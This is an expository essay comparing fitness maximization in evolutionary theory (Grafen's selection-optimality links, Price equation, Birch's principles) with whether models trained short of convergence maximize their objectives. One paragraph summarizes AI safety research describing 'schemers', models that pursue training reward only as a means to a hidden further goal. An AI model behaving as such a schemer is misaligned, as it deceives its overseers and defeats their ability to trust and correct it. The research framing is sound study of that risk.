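# Maximization at equilibrium and models trained short of convergence

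## The question and the terms it needs

Biologists who study animal behaviour usually assume that natural selection leaves organisms acting as if they were trying to maximize their fitness, roughly the number of offspring they can expect to leave. People who work on machine learning often reason that because training repeatedly adjusts a model to improve a score, the finished model must maximize that score. Both groups infer that a process that favours higher scores yields a product that scores as high as possible. Many population geneticists reject that inference even for organisms, as the philosopher Jonathan Birch recounts in *Fitness maximization*.

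The most elaborate defence of the biologists' habit is the formal Darwinism project. Its founder, the Oxford biologist Alan Grafen, proved four links between changes in gene frequency and optimal behaviour in *A First Formal Link between the Price Equation and an Optimization Program* (2002). Some of them hold while selection is under way, but the link that yields optimal individuals requires that no variant in the population is spreading relative to another, and that no variant that could appear would do so. If selection makes organisms optimal only under that condition, what can we say about a model whose training stopped while its loss, the measure of its errors, was still falling?

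### Selection

An organism's genotype is the set of gene variants, or alleles, that it carries. Its phenotype is what those genes and its surroundings produce, such as its height, the shape of its eye, and what it does on meeting a predator. *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization* (Grafen, 2008) uses one function from genotype to phenotype and another from phenotype to the number of eggs or sperm that end up in offspring. The paper assumes almost nothing about the first function, so its results do not depend on how many genes affect a trait.

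A gene frequency is the share of one allele, or variant, among all the copies of a gene in a population. If a hundred people carry two hundred copies of a gene and thirty of those copies are one allele, that allele's frequency is 0.15. Population geneticists describe selection as change in these frequencies.

Fitness here means an individual's expected reproductive success relative to the population mean. Expected success is an average over possible outcomes, which is needed because chance events such as lightning can kill a well-built animal and spare a feeble one. Fitness is relative because a gene spreads when its carriers reproduce more than carriers of the alternatives. Three surviving offspring is a good result if the mean is two but a poor one if the mean is four. A population's average fitness is therefore always 1, and selection cannot raise it. A claim that selection maximizes fitness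 in this sense has to be about individuals, namely that each has the fittest phenotype in some feasible set, the phenotypes open to it. Birch distinguishes this claim from the older idea that selection increases a population's mean reproductive success, which fails in many standard models.

An animal can have more offspring by taking food from its sister, yet fewer copies of its genes may be passed on overall, because the sister carries many of the same genes. Inclusive fitness accounts for this by also counting an individual's effects on relatives, weighted by relatedness (one half for full siblings in most animals). Suppose an act leaves the actor with one fewer offspring and gives a full sister three more. The actor's own success falls by 1, but the inclusive sum is −1 + ½ × 3 = +½, so selection favours the act. Grafen's 2002 proof does not cover social behaviour, but he extended the project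 to it in 2006.

### Training

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network does on its data with its current weights. Some training methods raise a reward instead of lowering a loss, but the textbook chapter *Optimization and Deep Learning* points out that maximizing a quantity is equivalent to minimizing its negative. "Objective" covers both loss and reward, and a model with the lowest attainable loss counts as maximizing its objective.

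Gradient descent is the usual way to lower the loss. It computes the gradient, which is how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats. The learning rate sets how large these steps are. The steps are noisy because each one normally uses only a small random batch of data. Developers also change the learning rate during training, often lowering it to zero by the end. *MiniLingua* (2025), on a small open model for European languages, reports 715,000 iterations, with the rate falling to zero over the last tenth.

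A language model first goes through pretraining, where it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. Its loss is low when it gives high probability to the token that follows. Reinforcement learning often comes afterwards. The model produces answers or takes actions, some procedure assigns them a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more probable. This changes the model's policy, the probabilities with which it chooses its outputs or actions.

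A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved during training. Developers can resume training from it, and anyone who has it can run it as a model. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) compared checkpoints of Pythia 160M, a small public language model, on a fixed sample of text. The loss fell from 3.734 at step 1,000 to 3.140 at step 2,000, 2.964 at step 3,000, 2.801 at step 5,000 and 2.677 at step 10,000. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is customary, the typical probability the model gave the correct token rose from about 2.4 to 6.9 per cent. Because the loss is an average, it can fall while particular behaviours get worse. Over the same steps, the model's accuracy at choosing which of two names completes a sentence dropped below chance before it recovered.

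### What converges

Researchers use "converged" to mean different things. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) describes three training runs as consistent with full convergence because the final gradients were small and the learning rate had reached zero, although the training loss had fallen throughout. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), the "final converged loss" is the lowest loss on held-out text at any checkpoint in the last phase of a run. A model can be converged in either sense even if better weights exist.

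Three things need separate names: the loss levels off, the weights stop moving, and the loss reaches its best attainable value. A network with a single weight *w* is enough to pull them apart. Let its loss be

L(w) = 3w⁴ − 4w³ − 12w² + 32

The slope of this curve is 12w(w + 1)(w − 2). The curve has a shallow valley at w = −1, where the loss is 27, and a deep one at w = 2, where the loss is 0. A ridge at w = 0, where the loss is 32, separates them. Plain gradient descent gives the following results.

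| Starting weight | Learning rate | Where the weight goes | Loss at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.01 throughout | settles at −1 | 27 |
| 1 | 0.01 throughout | settles at 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.01 for two steps, then zero | stops at 1.49 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 0.03 throughout | hops between 1.70 and 2.20 | 2.1 on average |

When the weight starts at −2, it comes to rest and the loss levels off at 27, even though a loss of 0 was available on the other side of the ridge. Something similar happens in small real networks. *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks* (2024) describes a network whose training loss had stuck at about 0.082. Resuming training with a shrinking learning rate lowered the loss only to a little over 0.0815. The paper attributes this to a spurious stationary point, where the slope is zero but the loss is not at its lowest. (The noise in the data was about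 0.09, so a lower training loss would presumably have meant memorizing noise.) Other plateaus are temporary. At a saddle point, the slope is zero but the loss still decreases in some direction. *Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks* (2024) notes that several kinds of stationary points can produce plateaus in the training loss.

The run that halts at 1.49 leaves its weight on a steep slope. It stops because the learning rate has reached zero, which would stop the weight at any point, so the halt doesn't show how much further the loss could fall. The same is true of every pretraining run that ends because its schedule has run out.

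With the learning rate at 0.03, the weight keeps moving because each step overshoots the minimum. The average loss is nevertheless flat at 2.1, so someone who plotted it might well think the run had finished. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, found a similar pattern at large scale in an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The training loss stabilized, but the gradient did not shrink towards zero. One run of 300 passes through the data made no clear progress after about the fiftieth, and the gradient was still well above zero. A language model behaved the same way, though on a smaller image collection the gradient could vanish. Their theory explains why the average loss stops changing, but not how low it is. Lipton (2016), in *Stuck in a What?*, had already questioned whether networks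 whose loss has levelled off are at a fixed point, and presented evidence that they move large distances through flat regions.

In the toy example, cutting the learning rate from 0.03 to 0.01 takes the loss from 2.1 to 0. Pretraining shows a milder version of this effect. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, study a schedule that holds the learning rate constant for most of a run and then lowers it quickly. The loss stays high during the constant phase and drops sharply in the final one. They conjecture that the weights bounce between steep hillsides while drifting along a river at the bottom, and that smaller steps let them settle down to the river. Better data could also explain the drop in some cases, since developers often switch to higher-quality text for the final phase. *MiniLingua* attributes its own late drop to this switch. But *Lost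 in Backpropagation* (2026) kept the data the same and still reports considerable gains. So a flat loss curve at a constant learning rate is weak evidence that the loss cannot fall further.

### What "maximizer" may mean

Someone who calls a model a maximizer of its objective may mean that a process that favours higher scores produced it. This is true of any model trained by gradient descent or reinforcement learning, and also of organisms if the score is fitness.

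A stronger claim is that the model is an as-if maximizer, meaning that its behaviour attains the maximum over a stated feasible set, whatever happens inside the model. The training history does not guarantee this. In the run that starts at −2, every step lowers the loss, but the final loss is still 27. Birch makes the corresponding point about evolution, that selection could reliably drive populations towards an optimum and yet reach a stable stopping point partway there. Whether the claim is true also depends on the feasible set, since w = −1 is the best weight between −2 and 0 but a poor choice among all weights. A claim that something is or is not an as-if maximizer is therefore incomplete unless it names the set.

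The third claim is that the system has an internal goal of scoring highly, meaning that it represents this aim and uses it to choose its actions, whether or not it succeeds. Neither the goal nor the behaviour guarantees the other. A beginner at chess has the goal of winning but mostly loses. Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, explains that biologists apply the as-if description to organisms of any degree of cognitive sophistication, without supposing that the organisms reason about fitness.

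Writers on AI safety draw a similar distinction. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* observes that rival predictions about what will drive powerful AI systems share the same justification, which is that a system with any of the proposed motivations would behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes three families of motivation that meet this condition. Fitness-seekers aim at the influence that selection confers, or at something close to it, such as reward. Schemers pursue that influence as a means to a further goal. Kludges are bundles of other motivations that together happen to produce the favoured behaviour. A perfect score in training would be compatible with all three, but only a fitness-seeker could have scoring highly as its final aim. These arguments concern which motivations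 training could produce, and they do not measure how often it produces each.

### The argument

With these terms the worry about trained models takes the following form.

1. Selection theory proves that every individual is optimal only at a limit, where selection would favour no actual or possible variant.
2. The training of real models stops before it reaches a limit of that kind.
3. A system is a maximizer only if the process that made it reached such a limit.
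4. So trained models are not maximizers of their objectives.

People who find the argument natural tend to leave the third premise unstated, but the conclusion depends on it. The other two premises show only that one proof does not cover trained models, which might still be maximizers for other reasons, or close enough for some purposes. The second premise is also vague, because a run's loss curve can flatten, or its weights can stop changing entirely, before it reaches the lowest attainable loss. The conclusion could mean that trained models do not behave as if they were maximizing something, or that they have no internal goal. It cannot sensibly deny their training history, which an unfinished run has as much as a finished one.

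Path dependence is a separate objection. Even with a fixed objective, the final model may depend on its starting weights, the order of its data or its early training. In the table, the runs from −2 and 1 at a learning rate of 0.01 both converge, but at losses of 27 and 0, and further training would not change either. A run can also stop short of convergence without path dependence. On a curve with a single bowl-shaped valley, every starting point leads to the same minimum if the steps are small enough, but a run that stops early does not reach it.

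## What Grafen's links prove

The first premise of that argument draws on four theorems about organisms that link population genetics to optimization theory. Population genetics describes how gene frequencies change from one generation to the next, while optimization theory describes an agent picking the best option from a set. In *The formal Darwinism project* (2007), a mid-term report on his own programme, Grafen treats linking the two as the programme's essence. His 2002 paper proves all four links using advanced mathematics, and his 2008 paper proves simple versions of two of them with little more than school algebra.

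### The Price equation

George Price published the equation for the genetic side in 1970. To derive it, Grafen compares a population at two moments. Everyone alive at the second moment is an offspring of individuals alive at the first. For each individual i in the first group, pᵢ is the frequency of some allele in that individual. In a diploid organism, which has two copies of each gene, pᵢ can be 0, ½ or 1. wᵢ is the number of i's successful gametes, the eggs or sperm that end up in offspring. A parent with one copy of the allele passes it to each gamete with probability one half, so the allele's frequency among the parent's successful gametes may differ from its frequency in the parent. Δpᵢ is that difference.

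The allele's frequency among the offspring is its frequency among all the successful gametes:

p̄′ = Σ(pᵢ + Δpᵢ)wᵢ / Σwᵢ

Subtracting the parents' mean frequency p̄ from both sides gives the change, Δp̄:

Δp̄ = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)wᵢ / Σwᵢ + ΣwᵢΔpᵢ / Σwᵢ

If we now divide the top and bottom of each fraction by the number of parents, the bottom becomes w̄, the mean number of successful gametes. Multiplying through by w̄ yields the Price equation:

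w̄Δp̄ = C[pᵢ, wᵢ] + E[wᵢΔpᵢ]

C is the covariance across individuals, which is positive when those with more of the allele tend to leave more gametes. E is an average over the population. The first term measures selection and the second measures any bias in transmission. If transmission is fair, the second term is zero on average.

In a population of four diploid individuals, two have 2 successful gametes each and carry no copies of an allele, while the other two have 3 each and carry two copies each. The mean number of successful gametes is 2.5, and the allele starts at a frequency of 0.5. The covariance between an individual's allele frequency and its number of successful gametes is 0.25, so the allele's frequency rises by 0.25 / 2.5 = 0.1, to 0.6. Counting gives the same answer, because 6 of the 10 successful gametes carry the allele.

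The equation holds for every allele and for any weighted sum of allele frequencies, which Grafen calls a p-score. If many genes each add a little to an animal's height, their combined contribution is a p-score, and the equation gives the change in its mean. The equation is this general because it follows from counting and takes the numbers wᵢ as given. Grafen writes that such statements have "the arid character of accounting identities". To connect them with design, he needs to describe what an individual could have done instead.

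### The optimization programme

The other half of the project is an optimization programme. In its simplest form, it is the problem of choosing a phenotype φ from a feasible set Φ to maximize some quantity f(φ). It contains no genes, generations or population. Grafen thinks writing it out is useful because it lets us discuss the problem without claiming that any organism solves it.

Grafen ties the programme to the genetics by letting f(φ) be the number of successful gametes that an individual with phenotype φ leaves. Dividing f(φ) by the population mean would give relative fitness without changing which phenotype is best.

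The choice in this programme is among phenotypes for one individual, such as its height or its response to a predator. The older idea about mean reproductive success would need a different programme, in which the choice is among genetic make-ups for the whole population. Grafen argues that models in which mean reproductive success falls therefore do not bear on the question, because biologists who call an animal well designed are not talking about a choice among populations.

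### Scope and potential

There is scope for selection if the mean of some possible p-score is expected to change. *Optimization of inclusive fitness* (Grafen 2006) allows hypothetical p-scores, which assign a number to each individual whether or not any real set of genes would produce those numbers. Each individual's score can therefore be its own wᵢ. The covariance of wᵢ with itself is its variance, which is zero only if everyone has the same number of successful gametes. So with fair transmission, scope is absent exactly when all individuals have the same wᵢ.

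Scope can therefore exist even when no actual gene is changing in frequency. In the earlier example of four individuals with 2, 2, 3 and 3 gametes, the only gene that varies might be one that the second and third carry in two copies and the first and fourth lack. Each pair leaves five gametes, so the gene's frequency stays at 0.5. There is still scope, because a gene carried by only the third and fourth would spread.

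Potential for selection concerns options that nobody may be using yet. Pick one individual, switch her phenotype to some other option in the feasible set, and leave everyone else alone. Give her a p-score of 1 and everyone else a p-score of 0, as though she alone carried a mutation that caused the switch. If everyone did equally well beforehand, the covariance is

(n − 1)/n² × δ

where n is the number of individuals and δ is the number of gametes that she gains. The first factor is positive whenever n is greater than one, so the imagined mutation spreads if δ is positive. There is no potential if no individual could gain by switching to any option in the set.

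The proviso about everyone doing equally well is needed because an individual already far above average could switch to something slightly worse and still out-reproduce the rest. Her p-score would rise even though the switch harmed her.

Now suppose that all four individuals have 2 successful gametes, and that some feasible phenotype would yield 3. The population has no scope, because all four have the same number. It still has potential, because if one individual switched to that phenotype, she would contribute 3 gametes out of 9, and her share would rise from a quarter to a third.

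### The four links and their proofs

Grafen proves four links in the 2002 paper. In each of them, "optimal" means optimal in relation to a stated feasible set.

1. If every individual is optimal, there is neither scope nor potential for selection.
2. If all individuals attain the same value of the maximand, but a feasible option has a higher one, there is potential but no scope.
3. If individuals attain different values, there is scope, and the expected change in every p-score equals its covariance with the attained values.
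4. If there is neither scope nor potential, every individual is optimal.

The first three links go from optimization to genetics. Link 1 assumes that every individual solves the programme. They must all attain the same value, since anyone with a lower value would not have solved it. If they all leave the same number of gametes, that number has zero covariance with any p-score. Fair transmission removes the other term of the Price equation, so no p-score is expected to change. Since no feasible option is better than what they already have, δ is never positive and there is no potential.

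Link 2 uses half of that reasoning. Equal values rule out scope, but a better option exists, and switching to it would make δ positive. In Link 3, individuals differ, so a score equal to each one's attained value has positive covariance with that value, and there is scope. The rest of Link 3 is the Price equation with relative success as the maximand. In the population with 2, 2, 3 and 3 gametes, the relative values are 0.8, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.2. Their covariance with the allele that the last two carry is 0.1, which is the rise computed earlier.

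Link 4 runs in the opposite direction. If no possible p-score is expected to change, all individuals must have equal success, because otherwise their success, used as a p-score, would be expected to change. If there is also no potential, no feasible option would give anyone more success, so everyone is optimal.

The same four individuals can illustrate all the links:

| Successful gametes | Best feasible number | Scope | Potential | Links whose if-clause is true |
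|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3 | no | yes | 2 |
| 2, 2, 3, 3 | 3 | yes | yes | 3 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | no | no | 1 and 4 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 4 | no | yes | 2 |

Grafen concedes that the simple proofs "mainly just track notation and have little substance". They become more informative when he adds chance. The maximand is then an individual's expected success relative to the population mean, which may vary from year to year. Suppose good and bad years are equally likely, and the average individual in a large population leaves 3 offspring in a good year and 1 in a bad one. An individual that does exactly this expects 2 offspring and has a fitness of 1. Another that leaves 2 every year also expects 2, but its fitness is ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 2/1, or about 1.33. An extra offspring counts for more in a bad year because it is a larger share of a smaller generation. Without a proof, it would be hard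 to know which kind of average selection favours.

### What holds while selection is under way

Selection and optimality are connected even away from equilibrium, because Links 2 and 3 apply to populations that are not at an optimum, and Link 3 applies while selection is changing them. Grafen stresses this in both the 2002 and the 2006 papers, and contrasts his results with earlier work that covered only the final outcome of evolution. In the second row of the table, selection is under way, and Link 3 gives the expected change in every gene frequency.

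The conclusion that all individuals are optimal requires more, because both scope and potential must be absent. In the first row there is no scope and gene frequencies are expected to stay the same, but every individual has 2 gametes when 3 are possible. It would therefore be a mistake to infer from unchanging gene frequencies that individuals are optimal.

The first premise of the argument about trained models needs some care, because neither Link 1 nor Link 4 involves a limit. Link 1 supports the claim that individuals are all optimal only where selection would favour no variant, and Link 4 supports the converse. Scope and potential are properties of a population in a single generation. A population of four individuals with 3 gametes each, where 3 was the most possible, could lack both from the start. Selection may have to run for a long time before a real population reaches that state,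 but the theorems don't describe how a population gets there.

Okasha and Paternotte (2014) point out in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links* that exactly one of the first three links has a true if-clause for any given population. The individuals all attain the best feasible value (Link 1), all attain the same lower value (Link 2), or differ from one another (Link 3). The two links whose if-clauses are false hold trivially, because logicians count such conditionals as true. Birch adds that the first three links together imply the fourth. If there is neither scope nor potential, the population cannot be in the second or third situation, so it must be in the first.

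Okasha and Paternotte observe that two of the first three links hold trivially in every case. Grafen had noticed that some links hold only trivially in awkward cases such as heterozygote advantage, where the best phenotype requires two different alleles. He suggested that behavioural ecologists have what they need as long as the links hold in a significant way. But because two of the links always hold trivially, the distinction he hoped to use between trivial and substantive truth cannot separate populations in which selection produces optimal individuals from those in which it does not.

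Okasha and Paternotte also object to the wide meaning of "scope". A more natural reading would count only genes that the population contains, and on that reading the first half of Link 3 is false. The population in which only the second and third individuals carry the varying gene is a counterexample, because its members differ in success but no actual gene changes in frequency. They report that a later statement of Link 3 by Grafen omits this half. Their earlier paper, *Group adaptation, formal darwinism and contextual analysis*, found that the two readings have different implications for whether groups of organisms can be adapted. For individuals, the wide reading gives a stronger theorem, but "no scope" then means that everyone is equally fit.

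Okasha and Paternotte do see a use for the links as a theory of what fitness is. If two quantities both satisfy Link 3, every possible p-score has the same covariance with each of them, and so has zero covariance with their difference. This can be true of every p-score only if the difference is the same for all individuals. Link 3 therefore fixes the maximand up to an additive constant, which is useful because biologists and philosophers have long argued over how to define fitness.

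### Optimal among what?

The last two rows of the table describe the same four individuals, which are optimal when the best feasible number is 3 and suboptimal when it is 4. If the feasible set contains only the phenotype they all already have, they are optimal however badly they are built.

Grafen deliberately leaves the set of possible phenotypes open so that the links hold for any choice. Birch suggests that a sensible choice would contain the phenotypes actually present and the biologically feasible alternatives. Choosing that set requires knowing what mutation and development could produce, which the theorems do not supply. Okasha and Paternotte think that leaving the set open weakens the project as a defence of behavioural ecology, whose practitioners assume that the range of available phenotypes is wide. The links would hold even if development allowed too little variation for well-designed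 phenotypes to evolve.

The feasible set also covers what an organism can perceive. In an example from Grafen's 2006 paper, an animal must choose between eating and hiding. Hiding yields 0.9. Eating yields 1.05 if a predator is far away, but only 0.84 on average if it is near, because the animal then has a one in five chance of being caught. Suppose the predator is near half the time. The reeds rustle loudly 90 per cent of the time when it is near and 10 per cent of the time when it is far, and quietly otherwise.

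A deaf animal has to do the same thing however loudly the reeds rustle. Its best strategy is always to eat, for an average of 0.945. An animal that can hear should eat when the rustling is quiet and hide when it is loud, which raises the average to 0.9645. Always eating is therefore optimal among the strategies available to the deaf animal but not among those available to the hearing one. The hearing animal that chooses best behaves as if it had updated its estimate of the predator's position by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence. Link 4 covers strategies of this kind, so a strategy that is optimal in its sense can be quite sophisticated.

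### The assumptions

The proofs assume that there is no mutation. This is consistent with their use of potential for selection, which concerns whether a new variant would spread if it arose and doesn't require one to arise. Grafen expects that a realistically small mutation rate would not change the results much. Birch finds the assumption more troubling, because the long-run outcome of evolution depends on whether mutation can change how genes produce a trait.

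Transmission must also be fair, meaning that a parent's two copies of a gene have equal chances of entering each gamete. Otherwise, an allele could get into more than its share of gametes and rise in frequency even if all individuals were equally fit. All the genes in a p-score must follow the same pattern of inheritance.

A less familiar assumption is that every individual faces the same problem. Two plants with the same phenotype might leave 3 seeds on good soil and 2 on poor soil. The assumption holds if chance decided where each landed, because their expected success was then equal. If one was bound to get the good soil, their expected success differs and there is scope for selection, though neither plant may have had a better phenotype available. Chance events need not be independent for the assumption to hold. Grafen's proof allows individuals to form pairs in which exactly one member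 dies, provided that each is equally likely to die.

The 2002 version has a further complication in small populations, because an individual that leaves more offspring also raises the mean by which we divide its success. The size of this effect depends on the individual's previous phenotype, so Links 1 and 4 and part of Link 2 require either an infinite population or one in which everyone has the same phenotype. The 2008 version avoids this by holding the mean fixed when one individual switches phenotype.

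Finally, the 2002 and 2008 proofs exclude social behaviour, because they assume that an individual's success depends only on its own phenotype and on chance. The 2002 paper also excludes frequency dependence, where the success of a phenotype depends on how common it is. Birch describes a proposal by the biologists Andy Gardner and John Welch to count the mix of phenotypes in the population as part of everyone's environment. The links would then hold, but selection could change the mix, so a strategy that is optimal in one generation could stop being optimal in the next.

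### Social behaviour

Grafen's 2006 extension drops the assumption that there is no social behaviour. The Price equation still holds when animals help or harm each other, but wᵢ now includes help that i received and did not control. wᵢ also leaves out the effects of i's actions on its relatives, such as a sister whose food it took.

Grafen therefore regroups the same total by the individual who causes each effect rather than the one who receives it, and multiplies effects on others by relatedness. This leaves a remainder, and the relatedness values must be those that make it negligible. The maximand is now inclusive fitness, and four propositions parallel to the 2002 links follow by much the same steps.

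The extension also requires that the effects of different actions on an individual's reproduction simply add up, and that the actor alone determines what its action does. Grafen doesn't think additivity is generally realistic. In his hypothetical example, four cooperating insect sisters have a 60 per cent chance of founding a nest, while two have only a 10 per cent chance. A third and fourth daughter are then worth much more to their mother than the first two, so individuals with different numbers of daughters don't face the same problem. The 2006 proof still excludes frequency dependence.

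Inclusive fitness can differ between genes in the same body. Relatedness between full sisters is ½ for most human genes but ¾ for genes on the X chromosome. Suppose an act leaves a woman with 2 fewer offspring and her full sister with 3 more. The change in inclusive fitness is −2 + ½ × 3 = −½ for most of her genes, so selection on them opposes the act, but it is −2 + ¾ × 3 = +¼ for her X-linked genes, so selection on those favours it. Grafen expects the majority of genes to prevail, because a complicated adaptation takes many genes to build. But the links apply separately to each group of genes with the same inheritance and relatedness, so the claim that an organism as a whole maximizes one quantity depends on this further argument that the majority prevails.

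### Why the equation predicts no destination

The Price equation gives the change in a mean over one generation. Applying it to a second generation would require each offspring's pᵢ and wᵢ, which depend on how the successful gametes combine into individuals. Grafen's assumptions don't specify how they combine. Theorists call this inability to project past one generation dynamic insufficiency.

In the population with 2, 2, 3 and 3 gametes, the ten successful gametes form five offspring and contain six copies of the allele. Three offspring might have two copies each and the other two none, or one might have two copies and the other four one each. The frequency is 0.6 either way, but if a single copy produces a different phenotype from two copies, the two sets of offspring may evolve in different directions. The equation gives the same result for both, so we can't use it to predict where either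 population will end up.

Grafen accepts this limitation in exchange for generality. The links are exact within their scope, and they hold regardless of who mates with whom. A complete account would require the genomes of all the parents and a record of which gametes met, which biologists can't obtain for most of the animals whose behaviour they study. He also thinks it very unlikely that a fuller theory would yield a different maximand, since the links would still hold in it.

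But because of this limitation, no one can predict from the links alone that organisms will be optimal. Grafen acknowledges that the links don't themselves specify when we should expect organisms to be optimal, and that such a conclusion would need further assumptions about the dynamics. He still thinks the results suggest that populations at equilibrium will often be at or close to a state in which every individual is optimal. The proofs give little support for "often", since they would hold even if genetic obstacles to the best phenotype were everywhere. Okasha and Paternotte conclude that biologists who assume maximization are betting that such obstacles are rare or that selection eventually overcomes them. They argue that if research based on this assumption succeeds, its success justifies the assumption.

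## Why equilibrium and optimality come apart

Grafen suggests that populations at equilibrium will often be close to optimal, but he doesn't mention stable equilibrium in his proofs. A stable equilibrium is a state to which a population returns after a small disturbance. The proofs instead require the absence of scope and potential for selection, which Birch argues is neither necessary nor sufficient for a stable equilibrium.

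### Four principles

Birch distinguishes four claims that the phrase "natural selection maximizes fitness" can express. They differ in whether they concern a population's mean fitness or the fitness of each individual, and in whether they concern the population's equilibrium or the direction in which selection moves the population.

| | At equilibrium | During change |
|---|---|---|
| Mean fitness | MAX-A: a population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if its mean fitness is at a maximum | MAX-B: away from equilibrium, selection reliably moves a population towards greater mean fitness |
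| Individual fitness | MAX-C: a population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if every individual has the fittest phenotype in the feasible set | MAX-D: away from equilibrium, selection reliably moves a population towards a state in which every individual has the fittest phenotype in the feasible set |

The two principles about change allow that other factors may keep the population from reaching the maximum. The two principles about mean fitness need an absolute measure of fitness, such as the chance of surviving or the number of offspring, because fitness relative to the population mean always averages 1.

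MAX-A and MAX-B come from the geneticist Sewall Wright's 1932 picture of a population climbing a landscape whose height is the population's mean fitness. MAX-C and MAX-D are closer to what behavioural ecologists assume and to what Grafen wants to defend. In *Fitness maximization*, Birch argues that none of the four entails any of the others.

### A stable equilibrium with unfit individuals

Sickle-cell anaemia is the textbook case. The gene involved has a common allele, A, and a sickle allele, S. People with two copies of S have the disease, while people with one copy of each (heterozygotes) don't, and they resist malaria better than people with two copies of A. As an illustration, suppose that where malaria is common, the chances of surviving to adulthood, relative to AS, are 0.9 for AA, 1 for AS and 0.2 for SS.

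Let p be the frequency of A, and suppose that people mate at random. An A allele is then paired with another A with probability p and with an S with probability 1 − p, so its carriers survive at an average rate of 0.9p + (1 − p). For an S allele, the average is p + 0.2(1 − p). The two averages are equal when 0.9p = 0.8, which gives p = 0.889. If A is rarer than this, its carriers survive at a higher average rate and A spreads. If A is more common, S spreads. The equilibrium is therefore stable.

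| Genotype | Share of births at equilibrium | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 79.0% | 0.9 |
| AS | 19.8% | 1 |
| SS | 1.2% | 0.2 |

Mean survival is 0.911. No other frequency of A would give a higher mean under random mating, so this population fits MAX-A. It doesn't fit MAX-C, because four newborns in five have a phenotype worse than the best available. Selection removes most SS children in every generation, but AS parents keep producing more.

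The population also has scope for selection, because its members differ in survival, and potential for selection, because malaria resistance is in the feasible set and selection favours it. A population can therefore be at a stable equilibrium without meeting the condition in Grafen's proofs. This matters for the first premise of the argument about trained models, which is about a limit. The sickle-cell population has reached a limit in the ordinary sense, since its gene frequencies have stopped changing and would return if disturbed, but most of its members are not optimal.

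### Optimal for one generation

A population can also be optimal without being at equilibrium. If everyone in the starting population is AS, with the same gene and survival figures as before, then everyone survives at the highest of the three rates, so there is no scope for selection. There is also no potential for selection if the feasible set contains only the phenotypes that the three genotypes produce. Grafen's condition is therefore met, and his theorem correctly implies that every individual is optimal.

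But half of a heterozygote's gametes carry A and half carry S, so random mating among heterozygotes produces a generation that is a quarter AA, half AS and a quarter SS.

| Generation | Frequency of A at birth | Share of births that are AS | Mean survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 100% | 1 |
| Second | 0.5 | 50% | 0.775 |
| Third | 0.613 | 47% | 0.843 |
| Fourth | 0.683 | 43% | 0.873 |
| Eventually | 0.889 | 20% | 0.911 |

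The first drop, from 100 to 50 per cent, comes entirely from the way parents' genes combine in their children, and the frequency of A stays at 0.5. From the second generation onwards, selection raises the frequency of A. Mean survival rises too, as MAX-B predicts, but the best phenotype becomes even rarer, the opposite of what MAX-D predicts.

Grafen discussed cases like these himself. They undermine the step from the links to MAX-C, but, as Birch says, they are not counterexamples to the links themselves. Birch thinks the links support only a modified version of MAX-C, which replaces "at a stable equilibrium" with "at a point with neither scope nor potential for selection". The modified version is true, but biologists can't use it to work out what populations look like at a stable equilibrium.

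### When mean fitness falls

The sickle-cell model suits MAX-A and MAX-B because it assumes a single gene, random mating and a fixed chance of survival for each genotype. Under those assumptions, mean fitness reliably rises and stable equilibria are maxima. In 1964 the statistician Patrick Moran showed that this breaks down when fitness depends on two genes. Deakin (1973), in *The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model*, lists the three results Moran proved: mean fitness is not a function of allele frequencies alone, populations generally come to rest at points that are not stationary values of mean fitness, and mean fitness may fall from one generation to the next.

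An invented example has all three features. One gene has alleles A and a, and another has B and b. An organism's chance of survival is 1 if its two copies differ at both genes, 0.9 if they are alike at both, and 0.7 if they are alike at only one. All four alleles have a frequency of one half. Suppose at first every gamete is either AB or ab. Half the offspring receive one gamete of each kind and survive with probability 1, while the other half receive two of the same kind and survive with probability 0.9. Mean survival is 0.95.

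Parents that carry one AB set and one ab set don't always pass them on intact, because chromosomes exchange segments when gametes form. Suppose 8 per cent of these parents' gametes are the new combinations Ab and aB. When an Ab gamete meets an AB gamete, the offspring's two copies match at only one gene, so its chance of survival is 0.7. Mean survival falls to 0.93 in the next generation and keeps falling until it reaches 0.87. At that point a fifth of all gametes are Ab or aB, and selection removes them as fast as the exchange creates them.

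This equilibrium is stable, but mean survival would rise if there were more AB and ab gametes. In Wright's picture, the population has moved downhill and stopped on a slope. The frequency of every allele was one half throughout, so a landscape drawn over allele frequencies would not show this movement. The population can move downhill because selection acts on how well a gene's present carriers do, and their offspring may inherit the gene alongside others that it works less well with. Geneticists call this dependence of one gene's effect on other genes epistasis.

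Mean fitness can also fall when an individual's success depends on what the others do. For example, a population of asexual animals might hunt in random pairs. Two cooperators paired together leave 3 offspring each, and two cheats leave 1 each. When a cheat hunts with a cooperator, the cheat leaves 4 and the cooperator none. If a fraction x of the population cooperates, cooperators average 3x offspring and cheats average 3x + 1, so cheats spread whatever the mix. The population's mean is 1 + 2x, which falls from 3 towards 1 as cheats replace cooperators.

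When only cheats remain, each animal is doing the best it can, since a lone cooperator would leave no offspring. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no individual could do better by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. The outcome is consistent with MAX-C if we judge each animal against what the others are doing, but it contradicts MAX-A and MAX-B. Sarkar goes further in *Formal Darwinism*, arguing that it is implausible that this kind of selection maximizes any quantity closely related to fitness.

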